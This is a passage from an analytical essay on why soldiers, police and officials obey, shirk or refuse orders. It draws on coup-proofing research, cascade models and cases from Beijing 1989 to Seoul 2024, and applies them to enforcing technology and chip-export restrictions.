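The last row of the table is the most surprising, because rulers set up rival forces to make themselves safer. This practice, called counterbalancing, allows one force to fight another that rebels. It is a form of coup-proofing, the measures rulers take to guard against their own armed forces. Rulers may also promote officers for loyalty or move commanders around before they can build a following.

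In *Military Defection*, Dahl (2016) found that security forces were more likely to defect from rulers who had used a broad set of measures to prevent coups, known as coup-proofing. Units resent losing out to a favoured rival, and a ruler with several separate forces finds it harder to know what is happening inside each. Coup-proofing can also make an army worse at its job, and Kingma Neu (2018) found that militaries defect more often when a dictator has threatened their ability to provide security. According to Pion-Berlin and colleagues, loyal units in Serbia and Georgia were at first ready to act against protesters but stood down, partly because they might have had to fight other units.

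Many countries have several armed forces simply because they face different kinds of threats. India, for example, needs conventional troops to face Pakistan and lighter units to fight insurgents. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, calls this differentiation and argues that it should reduce defection because well-equipped specialists expect to win. He tested this on 928 campaign-years (one year of one violent or non-violent campaign) from 144 campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006.

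He measured differentiation with the index

*D* = 2√*j* + Σ*s*ᵢ²,

where *j* is the number of ground forces and *s*ᵢ is each force's share of all personnel. A country with one army scores 3. Two forces of equal size score about 3.3, while two forces with 90 and 10 per cent of the personnel score about 3.6. The index gives more weight to unequal forces because a small unit is more likely to be a specialist than a credible rival to the army.

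Dworschak then let the effect of the index vary with *R*, a measure of a country's underlying risk of a coup. In his results, each extra point of *D* changes the log-odds of defection (the logarithm of the odds) by about

−0.58 + 0.23*R*.

Where coup risk is very low, at *R* = −4, raising *D* from 3 to 5 cuts the predicted chance of a defection in a given year from 76 to 14 per cent. Few countries are that safe from coups. At the median coup risk in Dworschak's data, about −0.3, the predicted fall is from roughly 42 to 16 per cent. Above about *R* = 2.6, extra forces seem to make defection more likely. He is less sure of this reversal, giving it a probability of 83 per cent even at very high coup risk.

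The data don't record whether a defection occurred in 336 of the 928 campaign-years, so the main model estimated the missing values. Dworschak reports that the result held without these estimates. The study still cannot show what would happen if a particular government reorganised its forces, since governments that can afford well-trained specialists probably differ from others in many ways.

### Orders that rulers never give

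A ruler who expects his army to refuse an order has good reason not to give it, because a public refusal would show everyone that he had lost control. Nennstiel reports that some generals have likewise been reluctant to pass on orders to crack down, even when they would have welcomed the crackdown, because they doubted that their men would obey.

This creates a selection problem for anyone who counts refusals. Imagine ten rulers, five with armies that would obey 90 per cent of the time and five with armies that would obey 20 per cent of the time. If all ten gave the order, 55 per cent of the armies would obey on average. If only the first five dared to give it, 90 per cent would. A researcher who looked only at orders that rulers had given would therefore greatly overestimate how reliable armies are.

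The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Croissant and colleagues studied only crises in which the police had already failed to contain the protests, so their 40 cases leave out every protest that obedient police put down in its first week.

Researchers disagree about which armies were ordered to suppress protests and which disobeyed. Pion-Berlin and colleagues record an order in Tunisia in 2011, and many accounts of the uprising say the generals refused it. Grewal writes that close accounts suggest President Ben Ali never asked the army to fire, although most people believe it would have refused. Croissant and colleagues classify South Korea's 1987 uprising as a loyalty shift, but Nennstiel lists it among the campaigns that made gains without much disobedience. Either description is defensible, because President Chun Doo-hwan prepared to send in troops that June but called them off.

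### Beijing, 1989

In May 1989 the Chinese leadership decided to use the army to end the student-led protests in Beijing. On 18 May the army's regional commanders ordered Major General Xu Qinxian, who led the 38th Group Army, to bring his troops into the city to enforce martial law. Xu passed the order on to his headquarters but told his superiors that he would not lead the operation himself.

A recording of Xu's 1990 court martial, about six hours long, became public in late 2025. In it he says that soldiers could not tell troublemakers from ordinary people in such a crowd, and that the crisis called for political means first. He also says that an officer who carried out the order might become a hero or go down in history as a criminal. The court sentenced him to five years in prison.

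The army replaced Xu and sent the 38th to Beijing. Its soldiers were among those who opened fire in the west of the city on the night of 3 June. Another officer, Xu Feng of the 116th Division, reportedly avoided taking part by keeping his men on the outskirts and out of radio contact. Neither man stopped the operation, because the leadership had brought in troops from several military regions and could do without a few reluctant commanders. As Croissant and colleagues note, no intact unit joined the protesters, and the army killed hundreds of people.

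The case fits some of the theories badly. The Chinese army had no history of large-scale abuses to hide, which should have made refusal easier. But it could learn from an earlier failure, when crowds blocked the troops who tried to enter the city around 20 May. The leadership pulled those troops back and kept them away from the residents for about ten days before sending them in again with live ammunition.

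### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, resisted them from the Russian parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered to defend it. The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August with paratroopers, interior ministry troops and Alpha, the KGB's anti-terrorist unit.

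A few tank crews had already defected and parked beside the parliament to protect it, but quieter refusals were more important. Officers from Alpha looked over the building, concluded that an assault would kill a great many people and told their commander they did not want to take part. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, kept in touch with both sides and held his men back. Boris Gromov, a deputy interior minister, also kept his troops out. The assault never took place, although three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next day, and the coup collapsed.

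Participants later disagreed about whether anyone gave a final order to attack, so this case too has a selection problem. Some also had reason to exaggerate their defiance once Yeltsin had won. But their fear of taking the blame was probably real. In January 1991 Alpha had helped seize the television tower in Vilnius, in an operation that killed 14 civilians, and Gorbachev then denied having ordered it. Soldiers who had seen that would have put *P* quite high, even if they did not expect the coup to fail.

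### The Arab uprisings, 2011

In Tunisia, Ben Ali's police could not contain the protests that began in December 2010, so he deployed the army. The soldiers did not fire on the crowds, and some took pictures with the protesters. Ben Ali fled to Saudi Arabia in January, and Tunisia was then a democracy for several years. Dworschak notes that Ben Ali had kept the army small and poorly funded. Under his predecessor, Habib Bourguiba, the army was well funded and helped put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984, although it disliked the work.

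The record is clearer for a later case, in which Tunisia's army declined an order to protect infrastructure. In May 2017 President Beji Caid Essebsi publicly told the army to defend an oil site near Tataouine from protesters. Ten days later, Grewal reports, the soldiers let the protesters break in and shut down the pump.

Egypt's generals acted more in their own interest. President Hosni Mubarak sent the army into the streets in late January 2011, and it announced that it would not use force against the people. The army then pushed him out and took power itself, so Croissant and colleagues classify the case as a coup. The army's restraint did not last. In July 2013, General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi overthrew an elected Islamist president. The security forces had come to see that president's supporters as an enemy, and in August police with army support killed more than 800 of them in Cairo, most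 in a single day.

In Bahrain, a Sunni royal family ordered an overwhelmingly Sunni force to clear mostly Shia protesters. The soldiers obeyed, and Saudi troops arrived to help. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found no significant divisions in the Bahraini military. The protest movement failed and the monarchy survived.

Bashar al-Assad of Syria used his best units, whose officers came largely from his own Alawite minority, against crowds drawn mainly from the Sunni majority. These units attacked as ordered, but many other soldiers then deserted, and the country fell into civil war.

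### Seoul, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the evening of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which could vote to end it. The commander of the army's special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and bring out the people inside. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that his superior had ordered him to remove lawmakers.

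Few soldiers openly refused. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled access to the airspace over central Seoul, delayed the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would explain their mission. Cho told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Soldiers inside the building faced barricades and staff with fire extinguishers, and they did not use the force needed to get through. Some later said they had expected an operation connected with North Korea. The police were more obedient and blocked the gates for much of the night, but many lawmakers climbed the fence. At about one in the morning, 190 of them voted unanimously to lift martial law, and Yoon complied a few hours later.

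The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It found that the Assembly could act quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively, and it gave Yoon no credit for either. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and gave his defence minister 30 years and the national police chief 12. By then the government had decorated Kim and Cho. Few soldiers could have known that night how the courts would judge the order, but they all knew what had happened in Gwangju in 1980, when troops enforcing martial law killed large numbers of civilians and the commanders later went on trial.

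Shirking worked in Seoul because the order was urgent. The Assembly needed only a couple of hours to vote, so a 40-minute delay mattered. In Beijing the leadership had two weeks to replace the officers who hesitated.

A more recent refusal brought soldiers to power. On 11 October 2025, after more than two weeks of protests in Madagascar over electricity and water cuts, an army unit called CAPSAT urged other troops to refuse orders to shoot, and then joined the crowds. President Andry Rajoelina fled the country. On 14 October parliament impeached him, and CAPSAT's Colonel Michael Randrianirina announced that the military was taking over. CAPSAT had helped put Rajoelina in power in 2009, so its earlier support for him was a poor predictor of its later loyalty.

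### Whether loyalty can be bought

Rulers have long tried to make refusal less likely by choosing their forces carefully and rewarding them. *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change* (Tófalvi, 2013) describes the usual theory that money and privilege win an army's loyalty and selective recruitment keeps it apart from the rest of society. The evidence is better for selective recruitment than for money.

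Privileges give soldiers something to lose, but an army that can keep them under the next ruler has little reason to fight for the present one. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had ties to more than 100 companies, with an estimated revenue of over $12 billion a year, when it helped suppress the protests of 2009. But it also had decades of indoctrination behind it, so the money may have added little. Egyptian officers also had profitable businesses, but they abandoned Mubarak. Some resented his son Gamal, who had been building a patronage network in which businessmen were replacing officers. Algeria's generals had a growing budget and a large share of political power when they dropped Bouteflika.

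Rewards also divide a force, because some units always get less than others. Nennstiel notes that rulers may do better with rewards that soldiers do not have to compete for, such as citizenship for foreign recruits and their families. A ruler who relies on cash must also be able to keep paying it, and some studies have found that security forces are more likely to turn on a government when the economy is weak.

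Choosing soldiers for their origins works better on average. In the table above, 65 per cent of armies whose officers had such ties to the ruler attacked protesters, compared with 35 per cent of the others. This method failed in the Philippines in 1986, South Korea in 1987 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. Recruiting soldiers from distant regions or abroad has a similar purpose, since they have no relatives in the crowd and may not speak its language. These methods reduce refusal by removing soldiers' ties to the protesters, which also removes a restraint on killing.

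Special units with unusually strong loyalty tend to be small. Suppose a ruler has a guard of 10,000 and needs 500 soldiers to control each protest. The guard can handle 20 protests at once, but 60 would require another 20,000 soldiers from the ordinary army. Nennstiel suggests that protesters can exploit this by spreading out. A government that wanted to guard or close many sites against opposition would face the same problem, even if nobody was trying to exhaust its best troops.

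In Syria, such an arrangement kept Assad in power for more than 13 years after the uprising began, with help from Russia, Iran and Hezbollah. But his loyal core could not hold the country alone, and the conscripts who made up much of the army were badly paid and had little reason to fight for him. When rebels advanced in late November 2024, many units abandoned their positions. Assad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December and fled to Russia four days later.

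## How individual choices add up across a force

A force can be much more or much less reliable than its members, depending on whether every member must succeed or only one, and on how much each person's choice affects the others.

### Chains, backups and common causes

Suppose, for illustration, that an order to shut down an illegal data centre passes through ten people, from the official who signs it to the engineer who cuts the power, and that each does their part 95 per cent of the time. The order takes effect only if all ten do their part, so its chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, each person would have to be about 99.5 per cent reliable.

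An order to storm a parliament also depends on a chain of people, which is partly why a few reluctant commanders could stop the assault in Moscow in 1991. But leaders with enough time can replace anyone who fails, as the Chinese leadership did with General Xu. If each of the ten people has an equally reliable substitute, a step fails only once in 400 attempts, and the chain works about 98 per cent of the time.

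Only one enforcer has to catch a shipment of contraband to stop it. Suppose a crate of restricted chips has to get past a compliance officer at the exporter, a customs officer and an inspector at the destination, each of whom would stop it 80 per cent of the time. If they succeed or fail independently, at least one of them will stop the crate 99.2 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2³).

But enforcers often fail together. All three may rely on the same forged certificate, or the head of an agency may have told everyone to leave a certain company alone. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose such a cause has a 10 per cent chance of disabling all three. The restriction then holds with probability 0.9 × 0.992, or about 89 per cent.

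| Number of enforcers | Shipment stopped if they fail independently | Shipment stopped with a 10% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 89.97% |

Adding enforcers never raises the last column above 90 per cent. An agency that already has three enforcers would gain less than one percentage point by hiring a hundred more, but almost ten by removing the common cause. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case are an alleged example of a common cause.

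In *Strength in Numbers?*, Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) use a formal model of authoritarian governments to argue that a government can have a higher security budget and less capacity to repress if corruption and similar problems grow inside its security services. Researchers who measure a force's strength by its budget or headcount may therefore misjudge which forces are stronger.

### Thresholds and cascades

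Soldiers watch one another when deciding whether to obey, which makes a large force harder to predict than if each soldier decided independently. If each of 1,000 soldiers independently had a 60 per cent chance of obeying an order to clear a square, the number who obeyed would nearly always be between 550 and 650. A commander who needed 500 could count on having enough.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled decisions like these. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before he will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for him. Granovetter's main example was a riot. Of 100 people in a square, one has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and the two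 of them bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins him and the riot ends.

In a company of 100 soldiers deciding whether to refuse an order, one refusal could lead to another until all 100 refuse. A run of refusals in which each makes the next more likely is called a cascade. Now suppose that in an otherwise identical company, the one soldier who would follow a single refuser is on leave, and a slightly more cautious man has taken his place. One soldier refuses and the other 99 obey. Although the companies differ by only one man, an inquiry would probably conclude that the first was mutinous and the second was loyal apart from one troublemaker.

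In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share who have acted by time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds are close together, only a handful of people act. As the spread widens, the number rises slowly to about six, until the standard deviation reaches about 12.2. It then jumps to nearly 100. Two companies with the same average attitude could therefore behave in opposite ways because opinions in one were very slightly more varied.

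Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. If 1 per cent of a large population has each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and crowds of 100 form at random, Granovetter calculates that 37 per cent of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14 per cent will have exactly one starter and nobody willing to follow. About half of all crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the population exactly.

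Friendships change the result again. Suppose a soldier will refuse once half of his company has, and he gives a friend's choice twice the weight of a stranger's. If 48 of the 100 soldiers have refused, including 15 of his 20 friends, he counts 63 refusals out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins them. Friendships can also prevent a cascade. When Granovetter's colleague added them to a simulation of the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common outcome in most versions was a single rioter.

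A soldier's threshold depends partly on the motives in the formula for refusal. The soldier in the earlier example obeys if he thinks the ruler's chance of survival is above 56 per cent. Suppose he starts with an estimate of 90 per cent and lowers it by one point for every 1 per cent of the army that refuses. He will then refuse after about 34 per cent of the army has. A soldier who makes the same estimates but doesn't fear prosecution, and obeys as long as the ruler's chance is above 30 per cent, will wait until 60 per cent have refused.

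If many people refuse only after seeing two others refuse, that might also explain why Milgram's two refusers had more effect than Burger's one, though the experiments differed in other ways.

Granovetter's basic model assumes that everyone responds to everyone else, which he thought was often unrealistic. Soldiers waiting in trucks may not know what the next regiment is doing, and a ruler can keep them from finding out by separating units and controlling their radios. Soldiers' influence also varies with rank, and a colonel who refuses may take a whole battalion with him. Customs officers at different ports are even more isolated, and one can stop opening crates for months without the others hearing of it. Open refusal is therefore less likely to spread among them than among soldiers in a barracks.

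### Why attitudes are a poor guide

Nobody can see a threshold, and people often have good reason to hide their opinions. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) distinguishes between a person's private preference, which he would express in a secret ballot, and the preference he declares in public. The side he publicly supports rewards him, and the rewards grow with that side's size, but lying also causes him psychological discomfort. People who dislike the government therefore pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak, and those who dislike it most are the first to stop pretending. Each person who stops makes the opposition look a little larger, which may be enough to lead the next person to stop pretending.

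A government in this position can look secure until shortly before it falls. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. In spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. Kuran argues that such revolutions seem inevitable afterwards because they bring hidden grievances into the open, and some of these will fit almost any theory.

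Soldiers have even more reason than civilians to hide their views. If a general asks his battalion commanders whether their men will shoot, they will probably say yes, whatever they think. Anonymous surveys may get more honest answers, but they usually don't measure enough to predict a cascade of refusals. The 2025 survey of American troops asked which orders they would feel bound to disobey. Predicting a cascade would also require knowing how many comrades each soldier would want to see refuse first, and which comrades each could see.

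In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe and predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world. This prediction is hard to test because a revolution may also surprise people who analysed it badly. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tests Kuran's theory on simulated populations, treats political cascades as possible but rare.

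### Expecting others to refuse

Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu applied similar reasoning to the people who carry out repression. In *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, they model a leader who decides whether to order repression and agents who decide whether to comply. Their central assumption is that when a protest movement is powerful, repression succeeds only if enough agents take part, so each agent has to guess what the others will do.

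A simple game with two battalion commanders illustrates the point. The payoffs are invented for illustration and are not Dragu and Lupu's.

| What the first commander does | Second commander obeys | Second commander refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 4 (the crackdown works and he is rewarded) | −6 (it fails and he faces trial) |
| Refuses | −5 (the ruler survives and punishes him) | 0 (the ruler falls) |

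The first commander does better by obeying if he thinks the second will obey, and by refusing if he thinks the second will refuse. With these payoffs, he should obey only if he thinks the chance that the second will obey is above 40 per cent. Against a weak protest, one battalion could do the job alone, so his payoff for obeying alone would rise from −6 to 4, and he should obey whatever he expected the second to do.

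Dragu and Lupu conclude that when agents expect one another to disobey, a leader can expect disobedience too and becomes less likely to give the order. They call this the logic of expectations. Such expectations can restrain even soldiers who have no moral objection to shooting and little fear of the courts. A well-known legal ban on shooting protesters may also help by leading each soldier to expect that the others will hold back. In the model, expectations have the most potential to restrain repression in regimes between democracy and full autocracy.

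A game like this has two stable outcomes, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the soldiers will expect. Stalling also fits badly into a choice between complying and disobeying. An officer who says he is on his way and then takes the long route may leave the others to find out too late that they are alone.

In other models, leaders use or withhold force for different reasons. In *Repressive agent defections*, Frugé (2019) finds that leaders may order repression partly to make their fall seem less likely and so deter their agents from defecting. In *The Authoritarian Wager*, Slantchev and Matush (2019) try to explain why rulers sometimes permit protests that their security forces could reliably prevent. If they are right, a leader's restraint is weak evidence that he doubted his troops.

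A leader who delays repression can also lose the option of using it to deter people. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) shows that a government has an incentive to put off repression while the threat of it still deters people. If protesters cannot see how many others have joined, the government may wait even longer to keep the number unclear. Meanwhile, the protest may grow so large that punishment no longer frightens anyone.

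### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

By the autumn of 1989, people in the East German city of Leipzig were marching every Monday after peace prayers in the churches. Up to 20,000 marched on 2 October, and police with helmets, shields, batons and dogs used more force than the city had yet seen, according to *October 2, 1989*, an account by the museum Runde Ecke Leipzig. The government meant to prevent the next march, and on 8 October the country's leader, Erich Honecker, told regional party chiefs to stop further disturbances before they started.

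The historian Hans-Hermann Hertle describes the preparations in a 1999 article, *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* ("Police methods can no longer deal with this phenomenon"). The authorities assembled about 8,000 police, secret police, soldiers and militiamen, and sent some 5,000 party members and state employees to argue with the crowd. If a march formed anyway, the forces were to split it into smaller groups, surround them and arrest the leaders. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* reports that hospitals cleared whole wards and prepared extra blood. Many people feared a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier.

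The militiamen belonged to the Combat Groups of the Working Class, part-time units of factory workers under the ruling party's control. On 6 October the local newspaper had printed a letter in which one of their commanders condemned the protests and declared his unit ready to act. *9 October in Leipzig* says the letter was commissioned. On 9 October only one militia battalion reported at full strength. In five militia companies, between 40.2 and 58.3 per cent of the men turned up. Hertle writes that the rest had stayed at home or changed sides.

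More than 70,000 people began to march between 6.15 and 6.30 that evening, when the police had expected 50,000 at most. At 6.35 the Leipzig police chief, Gerhard Strassenburg, obtained a decision from the interior minister, Friedrich Dickel, that the forces should act only to protect themselves. Helmut Hackenberg, the party official in charge of the local operation, then ordered the forces to take no action unless the marchers attacked. He had telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership in Berlin, to ask whether to break up the march at the main railway station, as planned. By the time Krenz called back, the marchers had passed the station. The march ended peacefully, Honecker lost power nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

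The party leadership in Berlin sent the forces no order, but Hertle shows that a minister there decided against an attack. Popular accounts often leave out his decision and attribute the withdrawal to the lack of an order from Berlin.

Kuran's theory fits the militia well. The militia stated its public position in the newspaper letter, but about half the men in those five companies later showed a different preference. The march grew from 20,000 to over 70,000 in a week, which also looks like a cascade among the protesters. This growth took the crowd past the point where threats could deter it, much as in Jehiel and Leduc's model. However, the government had not held back beforehand, since its police had beaten people the previous Monday.

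There is less evidence of a cascade among the enforcers. The absent militiamen had made their choice before the march began, and Hertle's account contains no sign that absences in one company led to absences in another. If each man had been waiting to see what the others did, one might expect most companies to be nearly full or nearly empty. Instead, five companies were about half full, which looks more like the result of men deciding separately. However, a threshold model can also produce a turnout of about half if the thresholds vary widely.

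Dragu and Lupu's model would explain Dickel's decision if he doubted that his men would obey. Hertle gives more weight to the size of the crowd. Dickel's chief of staff, watching on a monitor in Berlin, realised that there was no way to push so many people off the ring road. Even a perfectly loyal force could not have done it. A few officials then stood down all 8,000 men at once, so individual thresholds had little effect. Since nobody gave the order to attack, we cannot know how many of the police would have carried it out.

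The officers' mood changed, or at least became easier to see. The next day the police's political department reported that officers were saying, more than ever, that police methods could no longer deal with the protests. An officer who agreed now had good reason to think his colleagues did too. That would have made an order to attack much riskier the following Monday, when the crowd was even larger.

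## How officials weaken a restriction without refusing

The officials who called off the Leipzig operation had one evening to decide, with 70,000 people in front of their men. Officials who enforce technology restrictions make much smaller decisions every working day, such as which crates an inspector opens or whether a licensing officer sends a follow-up letter about an odd answer. No one refuses an order in making these decisions, but together they can leave a restriction far weaker than it looks on paper.

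### Discretion at the front line

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account of such officials in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public, and argued that their decisions and routines effectively become the policy. They have discretion because no rule foresees every case. They also have more work than they can do well, and their superiors can rarely measure how well they do it. So they ration their effort. They take easy cases first, make people wait, sort them by crude cues and gradually expect less of the job. Lipsky saw these habits mainly as ways of coping, since many of these workers had entered public service to help people.

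Suppose a customs post receives 400 export declarations a day and has the staff to open 20 crates. The law forbids anyone to export a restricted chip without a licence, but in practice the restriction depends on how the officers pick the 20. If they pick declarations with mistakes in them, they will catch careless exporters but miss smugglers whose paperwork looks correct, even if every officer is honest and hard-working.

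In their 1997 book on American public employees, Brehm and Gates concluded that how hard officials work depends most on their own preferences, then on their colleagues, and much less on their supervisors. This is partly because supervisors see little of the work. A supervisor who spends half of a 40-hour week watching ten subordinates sees each of them for two hours, or 5 per cent of the time. Colleagues are there all day, and in Brehm and Gates's models an official who is unsure what to do copies others in a similar position. A recruit at a customs post, for example, learns how long an inspection takes by watching the officer at the next table.

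On this view, recruitment is an agency's best chance to influence enforcement. But the committed officials Brehm and Gates studied had chosen their work. Governments often assign enforcement of a new restriction to officials they hired for something else, who may care much less about it. The evidence also comes mostly from surveys and observation, which cannot fully separate the effect of colleagues from the tendency of similar people to end up in the same office.

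### Four causes of weak enforcement

The formula *v* + *d* + *qF* > *c* accounts for most of the reasons officials shirk. An official who sympathizes with the people a restriction targets puts a negative value, *v*, on the order's success. A bribe raises *c*, because doing the job properly means giving up the money. An indifferent official has a *v* near zero and stops when the work becomes tedious. Lack of expertise mostly falls outside the formula, because it lowers *m*, the chance that an earnest attempt succeeds. But it can also lead to shirking, because an inspector who expects to find nothing has little reason to look hard.

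A principal can sometimes tell these causes apart by looking at what gets through.

| Cause | What tends to get through | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Goods or people the official thinks the law should leave alone | Different staff, or a better case for the rule |
| Corruption | Whatever belongs to someone who pays | Better pay, rotation, independent checks |
| Indifference | Anything tedious to check | Recruiting people who care, measuring effort |
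| Lack of expertise | Anything hard to recognise | Training, specialists, equipment |

The pattern is only a clue to an officer's motive, because a corrupt officer will say that he did not recognise the goods, and a sympathetic one may say that he was too busy.

There are few records of officials' indifference, since prosecutors rarely bother with it. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) provides one of the better measurements, from a study of government nurses in rural Rajasthan who were often absent. A charity gave the nurses time-stamping machines, and the local government promised to dock the pay of those who missed too many days. Attendance rose sharply. Then local health officials began granting the nurses more and more excused days, and about eighteen months after the scheme began, it had no effect. The nurses had no apparent objection to health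 care, and the study gives no reason to think anyone was paying them to stay at home. Neither they nor their supervisors seem to have cared much whether they came to work.

### Sympathy: Malesherbes and the *Encyclopédie*

Guillaume-Chrétien de Lamoignon de Malesherbes directed the French book trade from 1750 to 1763. He supervised the royal censors and had a large say in what printers could publish. In February 1752 the king's council banned the first two volumes of the *Encyclopédie*, the reference work that Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert were editing, because it considered the volumes a danger to royal authority and religion.

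Malesherbes had to order the seizure of Diderot's papers. According to a memoir by Diderot's daughter, he warned Diderot the day before. Diderot replied that he had no time to find a hiding place for so many manuscripts. Malesherbes told him to send them to Malesherbes's house, where nobody would look.

Diderot's daughter was born in 1753 and wrote the memoir decades later, so she must have heard the story from others, presumably her father. Some accounts date the events to 1759, when the council withdrew the work's licence altogether. But the story is consistent with the rest of Malesherbes's record. After the 1759 ban, he let the publishers continue under a new licence for a collection of engraved plates, while Diderot went on preparing the text. The last ten volumes of text appeared together in the mid-1760s, after Malesherbes had left office, with a false Swiss imprint.

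Malesherbes also made wide use of tacit permissions, unofficial assurances that the authorities would not act against a book that lacked the king's formal approval. In memoranda on the book trade, he wrote that a man who had read only formally approved books would be almost a century behind his contemporaries. He also worried that bans sent printing business abroad, so sympathy with Diderot was probably not his only motive.

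Malesherbes was using his discretion when he granted tacit permissions, and the government largely knew about them. Hiding the papers was sabotage, but he did it for much the same reasons, which suggests how easily a sympathetic official can move from one to the other. Closer supervision of the book trade would have achieved little, because Malesherbes was the supervisor. Because of his post, he also knew where the police would not search.

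### Corruption: the Prohibition agents

From 1920 to 1933 the United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks. The federal government created a new unit to enforce the ban, with roughly 1,500 agents at first and fewer than 3,000 a decade later. The law exempted the agents from civil-service examinations, so politicians could give the posts to their supporters. In the early years many agents earned less than $2,000 a year, while the people they were supposed to arrest were often rich.

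In 1929 President Herbert Hoover appointed a commission under George Wickersham, a former attorney general, to study law enforcement. In its 1931 report on Prohibition, the commission counted 17,972 appointments to the enforcement service up to June 1930. Of these, 11,982 had ended without a finding of misconduct, and 1,604 had ended in dismissal for causes that included bribery, extortion, theft, conspiracy, perjury and breaking the Prohibition law.

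About one appointment in eleven therefore ended in dismissal for cause. This figure is a poor measure of corruption because it includes some offences unrelated to bribes and leaves out agents who were never caught or who resigned before they could be dismissed. The true share of corrupt agents may well have been higher.

The high turnover probably made agents easier to bribe. Suppose an agent earns $2,000 a year and faces a 10 per cent chance of losing his job if he takes a bribe. If he expects to stay for ten years and could not earn anything elsewhere, his expected loss is $2,000. If he expects to leave after a year, it is only $200, and a bootlegger can easily offer more. Two-thirds of all appointments had already ended without misconduct, so many agents could reasonably have expected a short career.

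Congress put the agents under civil-service rules in 1927, and the commission thought the quality of the force had improved since then. Examinations and secure posts give officials more to lose, and they keep out some of the people who want the job only for the bribes. They do much less to limit the size of the bribes, which depends on how profitable the forbidden trade is. A restriction that works well raises the price of smuggled goods, which increases the amount a smuggler can afford to pay an inspector.

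### Expertise: Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines

In the eighteenth century Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home. An act of 1718 punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers. Workers abroad who ignored an order to return could lose their property and their rights as subjects. Later acts banned the export of textile machinery and various tools. Parliament repealed the ban on artisans emigrating in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

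The best-known failure involved Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill. He sailed for New York in 1789, reportedly dressed as a farm labourer, with no drawings or models for a port official to seize. By the end of 1790 he had cotton-spinning machines running in Pawtucket, Rhode Island.

Machines were easier to find than knowledge, but customs officers still had trouble finding them. *Damming the Flood* (1977), the historian David Jeremy's study of the bans from 1780 to 1843, reports that the officers knew little about machinery and that smugglers took machines apart, mixed the pieces with other metal goods and shipped them in separate consignments. A textile engineer could tell what machine a set of rollers and spindles belonged to, but most officers saw only ironwork. They depended heavily on tips, often from manufacturers who wanted to keep machines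 from foreign competitors.

From 1825 the Board of Trade could license exports of otherwise prohibited machines. Officials now needed expertise to decide which machines were safe to sell, and customs officers needed it to check that the crates contained what the licence described. Machine-makers complained that they were losing foreign orders while smugglers and emigrants supplied foreign factories anyway. Their complaints and the growing support for free trade helped end the ban.

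The restrictions may still have slowed the spread of British technology. Smugglers charged for their risk, and an emigrant who left his tools and drawings behind had to rebuild machines from memory. No one can say how long any delay lasted. But harder work by honest officers would have helped Britain little unless they also learned to recognise what they were looking for.

An officer who opens a crate of servers today faces a similar difficulty. In the case against Fanyue Gong, prosecutors allege that workers put a false brand name on Nvidia chips. An expert could probably have identified the chips from the circuit board, but few people at an air-cargo terminal could have.

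### Sheriffs who announce that they will not enforce a law

Some officials make their inaction public. On 10 January 2023, Illinois banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles and large ammunition magazines, and required people who already owned the listed weapons to register them with the state police. Within days, at least 74 of the state's 102 county sheriffs had said they would not enforce all or part of the law, according to news organisations. Later counts were around 80 or higher. Many of the sheriffs issued nearly identical statements saying they would not check whether lawful owners had registered their guns or jail people solely for breaking the new law.

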